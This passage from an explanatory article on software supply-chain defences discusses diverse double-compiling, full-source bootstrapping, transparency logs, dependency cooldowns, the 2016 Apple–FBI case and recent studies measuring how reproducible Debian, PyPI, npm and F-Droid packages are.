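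Wheeler recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the compiler Thompson actually backdoored grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that its users noticed. Checking that a compiler reproduces itself exactly would catch this mistake, but a careful attacker wouldn't make it.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson brings in a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's developers built it from its own source, using an earlier build of that same source. The check then takes two compilations:

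```
stage 1 = A's source, compiled by T
stage 2 = A's source, compiled by stage 1
compare stage 2 with A
```

Stage 1 will differ from A because T generates different machine code, but both should behave as A's source specifies. Compiling that source with either one should therefore produce the same file. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't add them, stages 1 and 2 are both clean, and the comparison fails.

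If a different compiler originally built A, the first step uses that compiler's source. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

The proof assumes that T can compile the source, and that the compiler the source describes always gives the same output for the same input. The machine and the program that compares the files must be trustworthy. T must not contain an attack that affects this particular test, although it may be slow, faulty or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler argues that these conditions favour the defender, who can choose T after the attack has taken place, or write a new one. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source to check it for malicious code.

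The choice of T is the weak point in practice. Developers applied the method to GNU Mes, a small C compiler, and got identical files on three Linux distributions. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, since all three tests used versions of GCC and the distributions shared many components. The developers later repeated the test with another compiler, TCC.

*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) describes pnut, a compiler that can build itself and the C compiler TCC from readable source using any standard Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. Several shells exist, so a rebuilder can run the same steps in each and compare the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every shell used.

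### Starting from 357 bytes

The other reply to Thompson is to build everything from a program small enough for a person to check by hand, instead of relying on an existing compiler. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, starts from hex0, a 357-byte program. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, the project reports that more than 22,000 packages now trace back to hex0. An earlier version of Guix needed 145 megabytes of ready-made programs, which Cascadian considered too much to audit.

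Hex0 turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source is its own machine code written out as digits, with comments. According to the GNU Guix manual, anyone can strip the comments, convert the digits and get the program back. A patient reader could check all 714 digits. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds the next, and the chain continues through Mes and TCC to old versions of GCC and finally a modern one.

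Languages with their own compilers need their own chains of builds. Version 1.95 of the Rust compiler needs version 1.94, which needs 1.93, and so on. Cascadian reported in April 2026 that an independent compiler written in C++ could build version 1.90 directly, which leaves only a few steps to the current version.

These chains still depend on whatever runs them. Guix used a ready-made program to direct the first steps. On a Guix mailing list, a developer named Andrius described a version without that program, which needed an operating system kernel, hex0 and a second program of 737 bytes. Zakaria (2026) built tools for C++ from hex0 and added an automatic audit of every program that ran during the build. Besides hex0, the only program in the audit that the chain hadn't built was the shell already installed on the machine. Other developers are trying to start without an operating system,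 but they still need a processor. Wheeler notes that comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

An attack at this depth would need to survive every step up to a modern compiler and then recognise its target, which is far harder than replacing `make` on one server. For most publishers, ordinary rebuilding checks for the more likely attack, though a rebuilder who uses independently built tools provides better evidence than one who downloads the publisher's tools.

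### Why rebuilding and logging need each other

Without a log, rebuilders can't test a file that only a victim receives. The log makes that file's digest public. Monitors can't examine the file from its digest, but rebuilders can try to reproduce the digest from the published source.

| Attack | With only a log | With only rebuilding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered build, sent to everyone | An ordinary entry | A mismatch | A mismatch |
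| Tampered build, sent to one victim | An extra digest of unknown meaning | A match on the public copy | An extra entry that nobody can reproduce |
| Backdoor in the published source | An ordinary entry | A match | An ordinary entry and a match |

For rebuilding to work as a check, the log entry has to identify the source and the build environment, and rebuilders have to be able to obtain both. Monitors would also need to try to rebuild the release in every entry, including any the publisher never announced.

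Rebuilders can't replace a public log, even if the victim's machine requires them to confirm the exact file it is about to install. That check would stop an artifact that doesn't match its source, but the publisher could privately send the rebuilders a second, backdoored version of the source code. They would build it and truthfully confirm that the result matches the victim's file. If the machine also requires a public log entry for the source, the publisher has to show the backdoored code to everyone.

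### Rebuilding before the release

With an ordinary log, rebuilding may start only after users have installed the update. CHAINIAC, the update system that Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2017, moves it earlier:

1. The developers combine the digests of the source and the artifacts in a Merkle tree. Those who approve the release sign its root, and a policy file states how many must do so.
2. A group of independent witness servers checks the signatures. Some of the witnesses are also rebuilders, which compile the source and compare the result with the developers' artifact.
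3. The witnesses check that the release follows the last one in the public log. If enough of them approve, they jointly sign the new entry.
4. The user's machine accepts the release only with this joint signature, which takes about as little work to verify as an ordinary one.

Nikitin and colleagues distinguish such "verified builds" from builds that are reproducible in principle. With a verified build, a user who installs an update knows that several parties have already rebuilt it. An attacker who tampers with the build must capture enough rebuilders before the release.

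Compiling takes most of the processor time. In a test of six Debian packages, each witness spent between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time per package. By the paper's estimate, a server costing $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. Checking and signing a snapshot of all 52,000 packages in a Debian archive took about 20 seconds of processor time. For users, CHAINIAC added 16% to the data that APT downloads when it refreshes its package list.

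These figures come from a prototype. The team measured build times on four machines and extrapolated them to groups of up to 127. The extrapolation seems reasonable for compiling, since each rebuilder works alone, but it doesn't test how a large group handles failed builds. Large programs would also take much longer. The paper cites 32 hours to build the Tor Browser on a modern laptop, which would be an awkward delay for an urgent security fix.

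False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. In a separate test, the team rebuilt 127 Debian packages and compared the results with Debian's published digests. Twenty didn't match, including 12 of the 100 Debian listed as reproducible. Nobody suggested that these packages were malicious, but a system that requires a match before release would have held them all back until someone found the cause.

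CHAINIAC also assumes that enough rebuilders are honest and have a trustworthy compiler, so Thompson's attack would go undetected unless the rebuilders took the precautions described above. The paper suggests that companies with secret source code could show it only to rebuilders who sign non-disclosure agreements. Customers would then get some assurance about the build, but outsiders reading the log would again have a digest they couldn't test.

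Rebuilders can't catch a backdoor in approved source, such as the one in xz, so CHAINIAC would sign and log the backdoored release like any other. Its public record would keep the release available for inspection, so the attacker couldn't later withdraw it or pretend that only the victim had ever had a copy.

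## Whether exposure deters an attacker

A transparency log can prevent an attack only if the attacker would rather give it up than leave public evidence of it. *System Transparency Logging*, an early design from the Sigsum project, expects anyone capable of capturing a publisher's keys and release servers to be "risk-averse". If the attack were discovered, the attacker would lose a capability that was hard to acquire, and part of the operation would become public.

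The argument has four premises:

1. Users' machines refuse any update that is missing from the log.
2. Somebody reads the log and recognises the malicious entry.
3. Discovery costs the attacker something.
4. That cost outweighs whatever the attacker gains before the discovery.

Cryptography can guarantee only that machines refuse unlogged updates, and only while enough witnesses are honest. According to a later Sigsum design, logging "falls short if no-one keeps track" of the entries.

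The most likely consequence of discovery is that the attacker loses access, since the publisher can replace its key and clean its servers. Punishment is less certain, because a log entry shows which key signed a file but not who used the key. An attacker with a second way into the publisher's systems may lose very little. Whether the consequences outweigh the gain depends on the attacker's motives, and Sigsum's designs contain no evidence about those.

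An attacker who fears the log may also choose another method. The short outline of *System Transparency Logging* concludes that serving a malicious file to a handful of clients would no longer be the attacker's best option. The best option might then be to hide a backdoor in the release that everyone receives, since this adds no unexplained entry to the log.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a formal model of an attacker who avoids exposure. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied computations that several parties carry out together without revealing their inputs, such as an auction with secret bids. Earlier researchers mostly assumed either semi-honest attackers, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or malicious attackers, who may break the rules in any way. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing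 to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this was a fair description of many companies and institutions, because the embarrassment of being caught would do them too much harm.

Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × p. With ε at one half, a strategy that works 60% of the time carries at least a 30% risk of being caught. The definition guarantees this risk but does not establish how an attacker will respond. Aumann and Lindell expected attackers to weigh the risk against the benefit.

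The designer of such a protocol can choose ε. In the main construction, one party prepares several disguised copies of the computation, and the other opens and checks all but one. Three copies, with a matching setting for the inputs, give an ε of one half, and ten give about nine tenths. Nobody can calculate ε this way for a transparency log, because there it depends on how many people read the log and whether they can tell a bad entry from a good one.

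Aumann and Lindell also distinguished between cheats who keep their gains when caught and cheats who get nothing. Deterrence is weaker in the first case, which they compared to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An ordinary transparency log has the same weakness, since a machine may install a malicious update long before a monitor finds the log entry.

### When an attack pays

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let G be the value that the attacker can expect to gain before exposure, q the probability that somebody identifies the attack, and L the loss that follows. The attack pays if

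`G > q × L`

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose a spy agency has captured a release channel and wants to read one victim's messages. The access is worth 1 point a month for 36 months. The channel is worth 50 more points for other operations, and the agency loses the channel on discovery. If a monitor identifies the malicious entry, it does so after one month, when the agency has gained only 1 point.

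With a closely read log, q might be 80%. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 36, or 8 points, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 50, or 40 points, so the agency should not attack. If few people read the log and q is only 20%, the expected gain is 29 points and the expected loss is 10, so the attack is worthwhile. The expected gain and loss are equal when q is about 42%.

Now suppose a thief has stolen a signing key and plans to use it only once, to empty cryptocurrency wallets. The theft brings in 40 points within the first hour, and the key is worth only 5 points afterwards.

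| Illustrative case | Chance of identification | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage without a log | 5% | 34 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Espionage, log with few readers | 20% | 29 | 10 | Yes |
| Espionage, closely read log | 80% | 8 | 40 | No |
| Theft, closely read log | 100% | 40 | 5 | Yes |

The theft pays even though the thief is certain that a monitor will find the entry the next day. Better monitoring cannot change this, because q is already at its maximum. Only a larger loss, such as a prison sentence, would deter the thief, and a log entry gives the police little help in finding him or her. The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to disable an enemy's computers on the first day of a war and expects everyone to find out.

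Exposure does not deter every attacker. In September 2025, someone published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other popular JavaScript packages. These versions replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in users' browsers. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, they were available for about two hours.

In the espionage case, the agency acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. A log that nobody reads can still deter an agency that believes people read it. Publishers gain something by making their monitoring visible, because even a well-monitored log may not deter an agency that has never heard of a monitor catching anything.

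### Waiting before installation

A mandatory wait between logging and installation can stop an attacker whom exposure would not deter. The client refuses any update until its log entry has reached a minimum age, which gives monitors and rebuilders time to examine the update before anyone runs it. If they find the attack and block it before the wait ends, the attacker gains nothing.

This works only if

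`wait > time to detect + time to block`

With a 72-hour wait, a monitor that raises the alarm after 30 hours leaves defenders 42 hours to confirm the problem and block the update. If detection takes five weeks, the same wait only postpones the attack. In the example of the thief, if defenders block the update in time 90% of the time, the expected gain falls from 40 points to 4. That is less than the key's value of 5 points, so the theft is no longer worthwhile. If they succeed only 80% of the time, the expected gain is 8 points and the theft is worthwhile again.

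Someone other than the publisher also has to be able to block the update, because a captured publisher will not withdraw its own release. A package registry, the central server from which developers download libraries, can remove a bad version. If the publisher runs its own servers, clients would have to accept a veto from outsiders, who could then use it to delay legitimate updates.

The wait must also start from a date that the attacker can't falsify. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the libraries a project uses, measures the age of components called GitHub Actions from the date of the underlying code change, not the release date. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, points out that a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. Timestamped witness signatures on a log's checkpoint would give clients a more reliable starting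 date. Logging itself adds little delay. Under Sigsum's design, a publisher waits up to 5 or 10 minutes for the witnesses' signatures, which is too short for anyone to inspect a release.

### Minimum ages in package managers

Many developers already use waits, though these run from a version's upload to a registry, not from an entry in a transparency log. Package managers, the programs that download the libraries a project depends on, have begun to offer a minimum-age setting. According to Nesbitt's survey, the JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, followed by Bun in October and npm in February 2026. For Python, uv began accepting ages such as "1 week" in December 2025, and pip did so in 2026. Ruby's Bundler added a similar setting in June 2026, while Rust's Cargo had only an experimental version by August. Nesbitt found no discussion of the idea for Maven,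 Gradle or Swift's package manager.

The length of the wait and the exceptions to it vary widely:

| Tool | Wait | What can skip or shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days by default | Security updates |
| VS Code, for extensions | 2 hours by default | Manual updates, new installations, some trusted publishers |
| pnpm | Configurable | Packages on an exemption list |
| Hex, for the Elixir language | Configurable | A security warning about the installed version |
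| Debian's "testing" release | 2 to 10 days | Higher urgency |

Few projects delayed dependency updates when doing so was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By April 30, 2026, ten months after the cooldown setting became generally available, 135 of them, or about 9%, had adopted it. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions that had security as their only stated motive, 43 were prompted by a warning from an automated checker. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default, which probably matters more than persuading projects one at a time.

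The wait also has to cover indirect dependencies, the libraries that a project's own libraries use. pnpm and Bundler apply it to both direct and indirect dependencies. Controlling only the direct ones can increase risk. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found this for the related practice of holding libraries at fixed versions. In its simulations of npm, fixing the versions of direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies. It also left projects with more outdated and vulnerable code.

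### Urgent fixes

A waiting period also delays good updates, including fixes for security holes that attackers are already using. One reader of *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, argued that AI has made this worse because a language model can quickly work out which flaw an update fixes and write an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it. Other readers replied that most reported flaws don't affect most users, and that attackers may take days to reach any particular machine. These replies offer little reassurance to well-known targets or web browser makers.

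Dependency cooldowns usually exempt security updates, as Dependabot's does, but an attacker can exploit the exemption. The blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) describes an attacker who puts malicious code into a new version of a package and reports a vulnerability in the old one, so that users rush to install the new version. A reader on LWN countered that a vulnerability report draws attention, which an attacker might prefer to avoid. That attention may deter a spy who needs to stay undetected, but not a thief who needs only an hour.

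A captured publisher could label any release urgent, so someone else should decide when to skip the wait. Debian's security team already makes such exceptions for its distribution. In a logged channel, clients could accept an urgent update early if several independent rebuilders confirmed that it matched its published source. Somebody would still need to check the change for malicious code. Security fixes are often short, so a quick review is more practical for them than for a major release.

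### If everybody waits

Waiting to install a new release seems to depend on other people not waiting. Willison (2026) called it "our best defense right now", hoping that someone else would spot the attack. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that those who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. He suggests that the system would no longer make sense if everyone waited a week.

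Brockmeier reports two replies from William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post argued for waiting before installing new releases. Woodruff says that security companies and registry operators look for malicious releases whether or not anybody has installed them, and that some users will always want the newest version. He accepts that people who wait benefit from others' work, but says that companies with a financial reason to find malware quickly do most of that work.

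Whether it helps for everyone to wait before installing a release depends on how people find attacks. Before anyone installs a package, a scanner can inspect it, a monitor can notice that the publisher never announced the release, and a rebuilder can find a file that doesn't match its source. But a developer found the xz backdoor because a system was running slowly, and insanitybit asks whether discovery would have taken longer if fewer people had installed it. For an attack of that kind, a universal wait could simply delay both installation and discovery.

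Attackers could also adapt to a waiting period. Woodruff estimated from ten past attacks that waiting a week or two before updating would cut exposure by 80 to 90%. Insanitybit replies that those attackers expected their targets to update quickly, so their past behavior doesn't show what they would do if everyone waited. They might write malware that does nothing for its first month. GitHub concedes that its three-day wait does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system. However, a rebuilder could still detect dormant code, because the code changes the file's digest whether or not it runs. Waiting therefore protects users better when rebuilders check releases than when users rely on scanners alone.

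Paterson proposes that registries impose the wait themselves, through an upload queue. A developer would submit a release, and the registry would publish the changes and let scanners and volunteers test the new version for a few days before distributing it. The registry would also tell the package's maintainers that a release was waiting, so a maintainer whose key had been stolen would learn of the theft in time to stop the release. The queue would protect users who had never heard of minimum ages. It would help less against a publisher who willingly took part in the attack, and a captured registry could skip the queue for a chosen victim. Clients that check the age of a log entry themselves would not depend on the registry's honesty.

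### Apple and the FBI

Governments have different reasons from thieves to fear exposure. Both Sigsum designs cite the FBI's 2016 demand to Apple as essentially the attack they address. On February 16 of that year, a judge of the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* proposed that Apple supply a signed software image that would run only on that phone. The image would load into temporary memory without changing the installed system. It would stop the phone from erasing its data after too many wrong passcodes, remove the software's delays between guesses, and let the FBI submit guesses electronically.

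In Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, Bryan Ford, who worked on the witness cosigning proposal, considered what a required log would have changed. If iPhones accepted only images that a large group of witnesses had signed, Apple could not have supplied the special image without submitting it to them. The witnesses would have seen either two different images with the same version number or a version that ordinary customers had never received. Either would have shown them that something was wrong, even if they did not recognise the backdoor. The code that loads recovery images would have had to make this check, since the FBI planned to use recovery mode or a similar route. Keeping the phone offline would not have helped the FBI, because the witnesses' signatures are delivered with the image.

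How much the public would have learned depends on what the log stored. Ford expected security researchers to compare the special image with the standard one, but they would have needed a copy of the special image to do that. A log that stored only digests would have shown only that Apple had signed something unexplained. Outsiders could not have tried to reproduce the image, because Apple keeps much of its phone software's source code secret.

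None of this would have deterred the FBI, which wanted publicity. The FBI let Apple disclose the order on the day the judge issued it, although Apple had reportedly asked for secrecy. Ford thought the FBI cared less about the phone than about setting a legal precedent. The FBI already had the phone, and the man who had used it was dead, so a warning could not have protected him. The FBI wanted to get into one phone once and expected to lose nothing by exposure. This was a single strike under the payoff model, although Sigsum uses the case to illustrate a risk-averse attacker.

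A log would matter more if the order were secret. Apple could obey a ban on discussing the order, but the log would still show an image that no customer had received. A government that knew this in advance would have to weigh the value of the search against the likely exposure of its order. It could tell Apple to explain the entry as an internal test. A publisher could make that excuse harder to use by promising beforehand to release every file it logs.

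The government could also pressure the witnesses. Ford therefore wanted hundreds or thousands of them, spread across many countries. According to Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016), a state could in theory bribe, coerce or hack enough of them, but the secret would probably get out eventually.

Ford named two attacks that his proposal could not stop. An undercover agent employed by Apple could slip a flaw into the standard release, and a government could openly force Apple to put a backdoor in every iPhone. In both cases the log would contain nothing unusual.

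The FBI got into the phone without Apple's software. On March 21, 2016, it told the court that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. A week later the government reported that it had obtained the data, and the judge withdrew the order the next day. Apple had signed nothing for the search, so a log of its releases would have contained no record of it.

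## Experiments in rebuilding published software

Since CHAINIAC's test of 127 Debian packages, researchers and Linux developers have rebuilt tens of thousands more. The results depend heavily on who built the originals. A Linux distribution such as Debian compiles packages on its own servers and records how it did so, whereas a package registry such as npm accepts finished files from thousands of maintainers and usually has no full record of how the maintainers built them.

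### Building twice and rebuilding what users install

Only one of Debian's two tests, the one at reproduce.debian.net, can reveal a compromised builder, because it checks the files that users install. If an attacker planted a malicious `make` on one of Debian's build servers, the build-twice test would not use that server or check its output. It would compile the source twice with clean tools, get identical files and list the package as reproducible, while users installed the backdoored version. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the technique can detect a compromised build system only by reproducing the distributed files. In a follow-up to his announcement, Gevers (2026) described the build-twice test as a stress test.

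On the build-twice dashboard of Reproducible Builds, 95.2% of the 37,469 source packages in Debian's next version gave identical results on standard 64-bit PCs. Another 3.4% differed, and 1.0% failed to build. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reported these results for the distributed files in May 2026, again for standard PCs:

| Part of Debian | Reproduced | Source packages with failures |
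|---|---|---|
| Next version | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current version | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for the current version | 82.7% | 15 |
| Newer software offered for the current version | 83.5% | 32 |

Security updates have the lowest reproducibility rate, but only 15 source packages account for the shortfall, so fixing a few of them would raise the rate a lot. Users also install these updates most urgently and have the least time to investigate a mismatch.

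Users can look up the rebuild results for the packages on their own machines with the program debian-repro-status. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages had not been reproduced.

Other distributions that record their build environments also do well. Levsen, in *Reproducible Builds, a very brief summary of the last 12 years*, reported that about 12% of Arch Linux still needed work in 2025. Levsen also cited a study that found the reproducible share of the Nix package collection rose from 69% in 2017 to about 91% in April 2023. The collection has more than 80,000 packages, and Malka and Engelen (2026), in *Lila*, consider monitoring that many continuously a largely unsolved problem. Their system, Lila, gathers signed build results from volunteers and had received more than 150,000 by early 2026.

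### Debian's rule for new packages

New Debian packages first enter a branch called unstable. Once they pass automatic checks, they move to testing, the branch that eventually becomes the next version. Since May 9, 2026, those checks have included reproducibility. According to Gevers, the rule blocks new packages that fail to reproduce and existing ones that used to reproduce but no longer do.

Blocking packages that stop reproducing is the more useful part of the rule when a build server has been captured. If an attacker tampers with a package that normally matches, the mismatch keeps the new version out of testing until somebody resolves it. Users of unstable may already have installed that version by then. The rule also doesn't hold back security updates for the current stable release, because they don't pass through testing.

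Maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they cannot fix the problem. The release team can also ignore results on particular types of processor, and in May it exempted the small packages that Debian's installer uses. Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproduced can stay there for now. Each exception is reasonable for a project with tens of thousands of packages, but an attacker could exploit it, because a mismatch there has no consequences.

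### Finding the source of a registry package

npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems distribute libraries for JavaScript, Python, Rust and Ruby. An outsider who wants to rebuild one of these libraries must first find the right commit, the saved state of the source code from which the maintainer built it. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tested how often this works without human help. They took the latest release of 34,005 packages as of May 2026 and used only information available from the registry, the package file and the linked source repository.

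If nothing recorded the commit, the program looked for a tag with the release's version number. If there was no such tag, it looked for a commit from around the upload date that mentioned the version, and if that failed too, it used the last commit before the upload. It then built the package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published file.

The team accepted three kinds of match. The files could be identical byte for byte. They could have identical contents once the program ignored details of the archive, such as timestamps and file order. Or they could have identical code once it also ignored a fixed list of differences in documentation and metadata. These are the results for packages without a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file:

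| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Matches among completed rebuilds | Matches among all sampled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and is the relevant one for a user who wants to check an arbitrary package. Its figures are optimistic because they exclude packages with no usable link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. However, a better program might verify some of the packages that this one couldn't.

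The most common obstacle to rebuilding the packages was finding the source commit. Crates.io did best partly because its package files usually record the commit. Randomness in the builds was a lesser problem, since two builds of the same package were byte-identical in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the registry.

Tags do not reliably identify the commit a package was built from. In a study of 2,984 popular PyPI packages summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), matching by tag worked for 85%. Auditors would have had to search more than 10 million commits to resolve the other 15% by hand. A tool that matched file contents instead reduced this to under 65,000.

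### What provenance adds

Provenance attestations ought to solve this problem, and packages that have them match more often. On npm, 53% of the sampled packages with attestations matched, compared with 27% of those without. But projects that publish attestations may also have builds that are easier to reproduce. To separate the two effects, Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the packages with attestations again, ignoring the attestations and searching for the commit as before.

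The attestations themselves made little difference. They raised the share of matches by 0.8 percentage points on Crates.io, 1.5 on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Nearly all the advantage came from how these projects build and release their software. Requiring every maintainer to publish an attestation would therefore do little to make packages verifiable unless maintainers also changed their builds.

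An attestation can even identify the wrong commit. In some projects, an automated release job updates the version number in the source before building, but the attestation records the commit that started the job. In another study, this caused a rebuilding tool to build version 1.5.1 of the Python package freezegun instead of version 1.5.2.

Solarin and colleagues investigated why 134 packages with known commits still failed to match exactly. Of the causes they identified, 61% were different versions of build tools or libraries, changes the release job made to the source, or extra files it generated. The maintainers of the package tidesurf, for example, had used version 3.2.3 of the translator Cython, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and got different C code. In a trial with 210 packages, rerunning the original release jobs turned only one mismatch into a match.

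### Google's OSS Rebuild

OSS Rebuild is Google's system for rebuilding popular packages from npm, PyPI and Crates.io and publishing signed statements of the results. It tries to infer how to build each package, and people can supply the instructions when this fails. Solarin and colleagues ran it on 600 widely used packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already covered. It verified 158 (26%), while the team's own program verified 331 (55%). Neither could verify 39% of the packages.

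OSS Rebuild verified 46 of the 100 npm packages it covered, while the other program verified 39. OSS Rebuild did better because its tailored instructions handle JavaScript that the maintainers have heavily transformed. The other program also verified 74 Crates.io packages that OSS Rebuild didn't cover.

The comparison is limited because the team tested one version of OSS Rebuild and may not have used all its features. The two programs may also have applied different standards for a match. OSS Rebuild ignores differences in archive details such as timestamps, permissions and file order, while the team's program could also ignore differences in documentation and metadata, which may explain part of the team's better result.

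### What "equivalent" can hide

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied PyPI more closely, using OSS Rebuild and Oracle's rebuilding tool, Macaron. They started with 12,180 recent releases of popular packages and removed those with compiled components, which neither tool rebuilds. This left 10,449 releases written purely in Python. The percentages below are shares of all 10,449:

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
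|---|---|---|
| Rebuild succeeded | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Byte-identical to the file on PyPI | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
| Source code confirmed to match | 5,960 (57.0%) | 5,541 (53.0%) |
| Source confirmed and package equivalent | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

The paper's rates are higher because their denominators are smaller. Of the successful rebuilds, 15.4% with Macaron and 19.1% with OSS Rebuild were byte-identical. Of the rebuilds with confirmed source, 60.2% with Macaron and 78.9% with OSS Rebuild were equivalent.

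Many of the differences were trivial. A Python package file records the name and version of the tool that built it. It also lists the digests of its other files, so a change to that record changes the list as well. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that turns each package into a list of facts, such as the digest of each file and the value of each metadata field. It then applies rules that remove or standardise harmless differences, and treats two packages as equivalent if the remaining facts are identical. It ignores comments and formatting in Python code, and ignores the name and version of the build tool if the tool is on an approved list.

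If every rule is sound, an attacker can't change how a package behaves and still have it count as equivalent. An added line of code would still produce a different fact. Dietrich and White checked the rules by hand, not with a formal proof, so the guarantee depends on their review. The comparison also ignores comments, so an attacker could hide data in one, although other code would have to read the data and act on it.

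The looser comparison in Solarin and colleagues' study could miss more malicious changes. Its list of permitted differences includes Python's METADATA file, which names the other packages that an installer must download. If a check ignored that whole file, an attacker could add a malicious package to the list without changing any code. By contrast, daleq4py compares the required packages after standardising how each file writes them. The permitted differences also include generated `_version.py` files. Python runs these files when a program imports them, so a check that skipped their contents could miss a backdoor. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be too permissive, and do not treat this kind of match as proof that the differences are harmless.

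Equivalence also assumes that both builds used the same source. Dietrich (2026), in *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, examined 85 releases of 28 popular Java packages that Google or Oracle had rebuilt, where the source published with the rebuild differed from the source published with the original. In three packages, the builders had apparently used different commits. Most of the other differences came from code that tools generate during the build. One such tool, which writes programs for reading structured text, arranged its output differently across ten runs of the same build.

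Generated code is a good hiding place because reviewers who read the repository never see it. If an attacker captured the tool that generates it, the attacker's code would appear among differences that investigators have learned to expect.

### Old releases become harder to check

F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, itself builds apps from their source code. Some developers supply their own finished version, and F-Droid publishes those apps only if the two versions match. An attacker would have to compromise both the developer and F-Droid to get a tampered build past this check. F-Droid also rebuilds published apps on a separate verification server, but it runs that server too, so someone who captured the organisation could falsify both results. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) found that no independent organisation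 had yet deployed such a server.

Nanni and colleagues tested whether 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly could still be reproduced. The versions were published between September 2018 and February 2026. F-Droid doesn't systematically record the build environment, so the team inferred it from each version's publication date and recreated four generations of build machine. They built 15,831 versions (83.7%). Of these, 94% were still byte-identical to the published app, or about 79% of the original sample.

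Missing libraries caused 76% of the failed builds, and missing source code another 10%. Only about half of the apps from five years earlier could still be tested. If an attack goes unnoticed for years, a transparency log can still preserve the digest of the suspicious release indefinitely, but rebuilders may no longer be able to obtain what they need to test it. This loss is avoidable. Nix specifies and preserves build environments more precisely, and researchers could rebuild more than 99% of its packages even after several years.

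A package that matched recently can also fail a later rebuild. In May 2026, a user reported that Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the text-search program grep as reproducible, but that their own rebuild had failed. The build downloads translations from another server, so its result changes whenever somebody updates them. The user suggested periodically rebuilding packages that have already passed.

### When most mismatches are innocent

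These experiments measured false alarms, which determine how much attention people can give each mismatch. None planted a malicious package to see whether anyone would notice it.

Of the 5,908 PyPI releases rebuilt with OSS Rebuild, 4,777 were not byte-identical to the published versions. Solarin and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes per package looking for the causes of mismatches by hand. At that pace, checking all 4,777 for a backdoor would take about 2,400 to 4,800 hours. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who face so many false alarms start to ignore them.

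Discarding equivalent packages reduces the work to about 770 to 1,530 hours, covering 1,167 releases that differ and another 367 whose source the researchers could not confirm. But OSS Rebuild failed to produce anything for 4,541 other releases, so a backdoor in one of those would not cause a mismatch. AI agents could do much of the sorting. Solarin and colleagues already used one to test possible causes and a second to review its conclusions. An attacker could still try to make a malicious difference look like a common harmless one.

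A package's history also helps to narrow the search, though some histories are erratic. Nanni and colleagues found that 66% of F-Droid apps had reproduced in every version or in none, while about 11% had changed status more than twice. An unexpected change can be worth investigating even when nobody has attacked the build. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that a loss of reproducibility had exposed an issue with the security policies of AppArmor, which restricts what Linux programs can do.

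A captured maintainer could add the build date to a program, wait until people were used to the harmless mismatches it caused, and then tamper with the build. Debian's rule would block the package as soon as the date stopped it from reproducing. The registries in these studies do not require a match, so the added date might go unnoticed there.

### Software that nobody outside can rebuild

All of these rates describe open-source software. Outsiders cannot rebuild Windows, iOS or most commercial apps because they don't have the source code, so the experiments provide no evidence about some of the release channels that reach the most people. A company could let selected rebuilders see its code in confidence, as Nikitin and colleagues suggested, but these studies did not test this.

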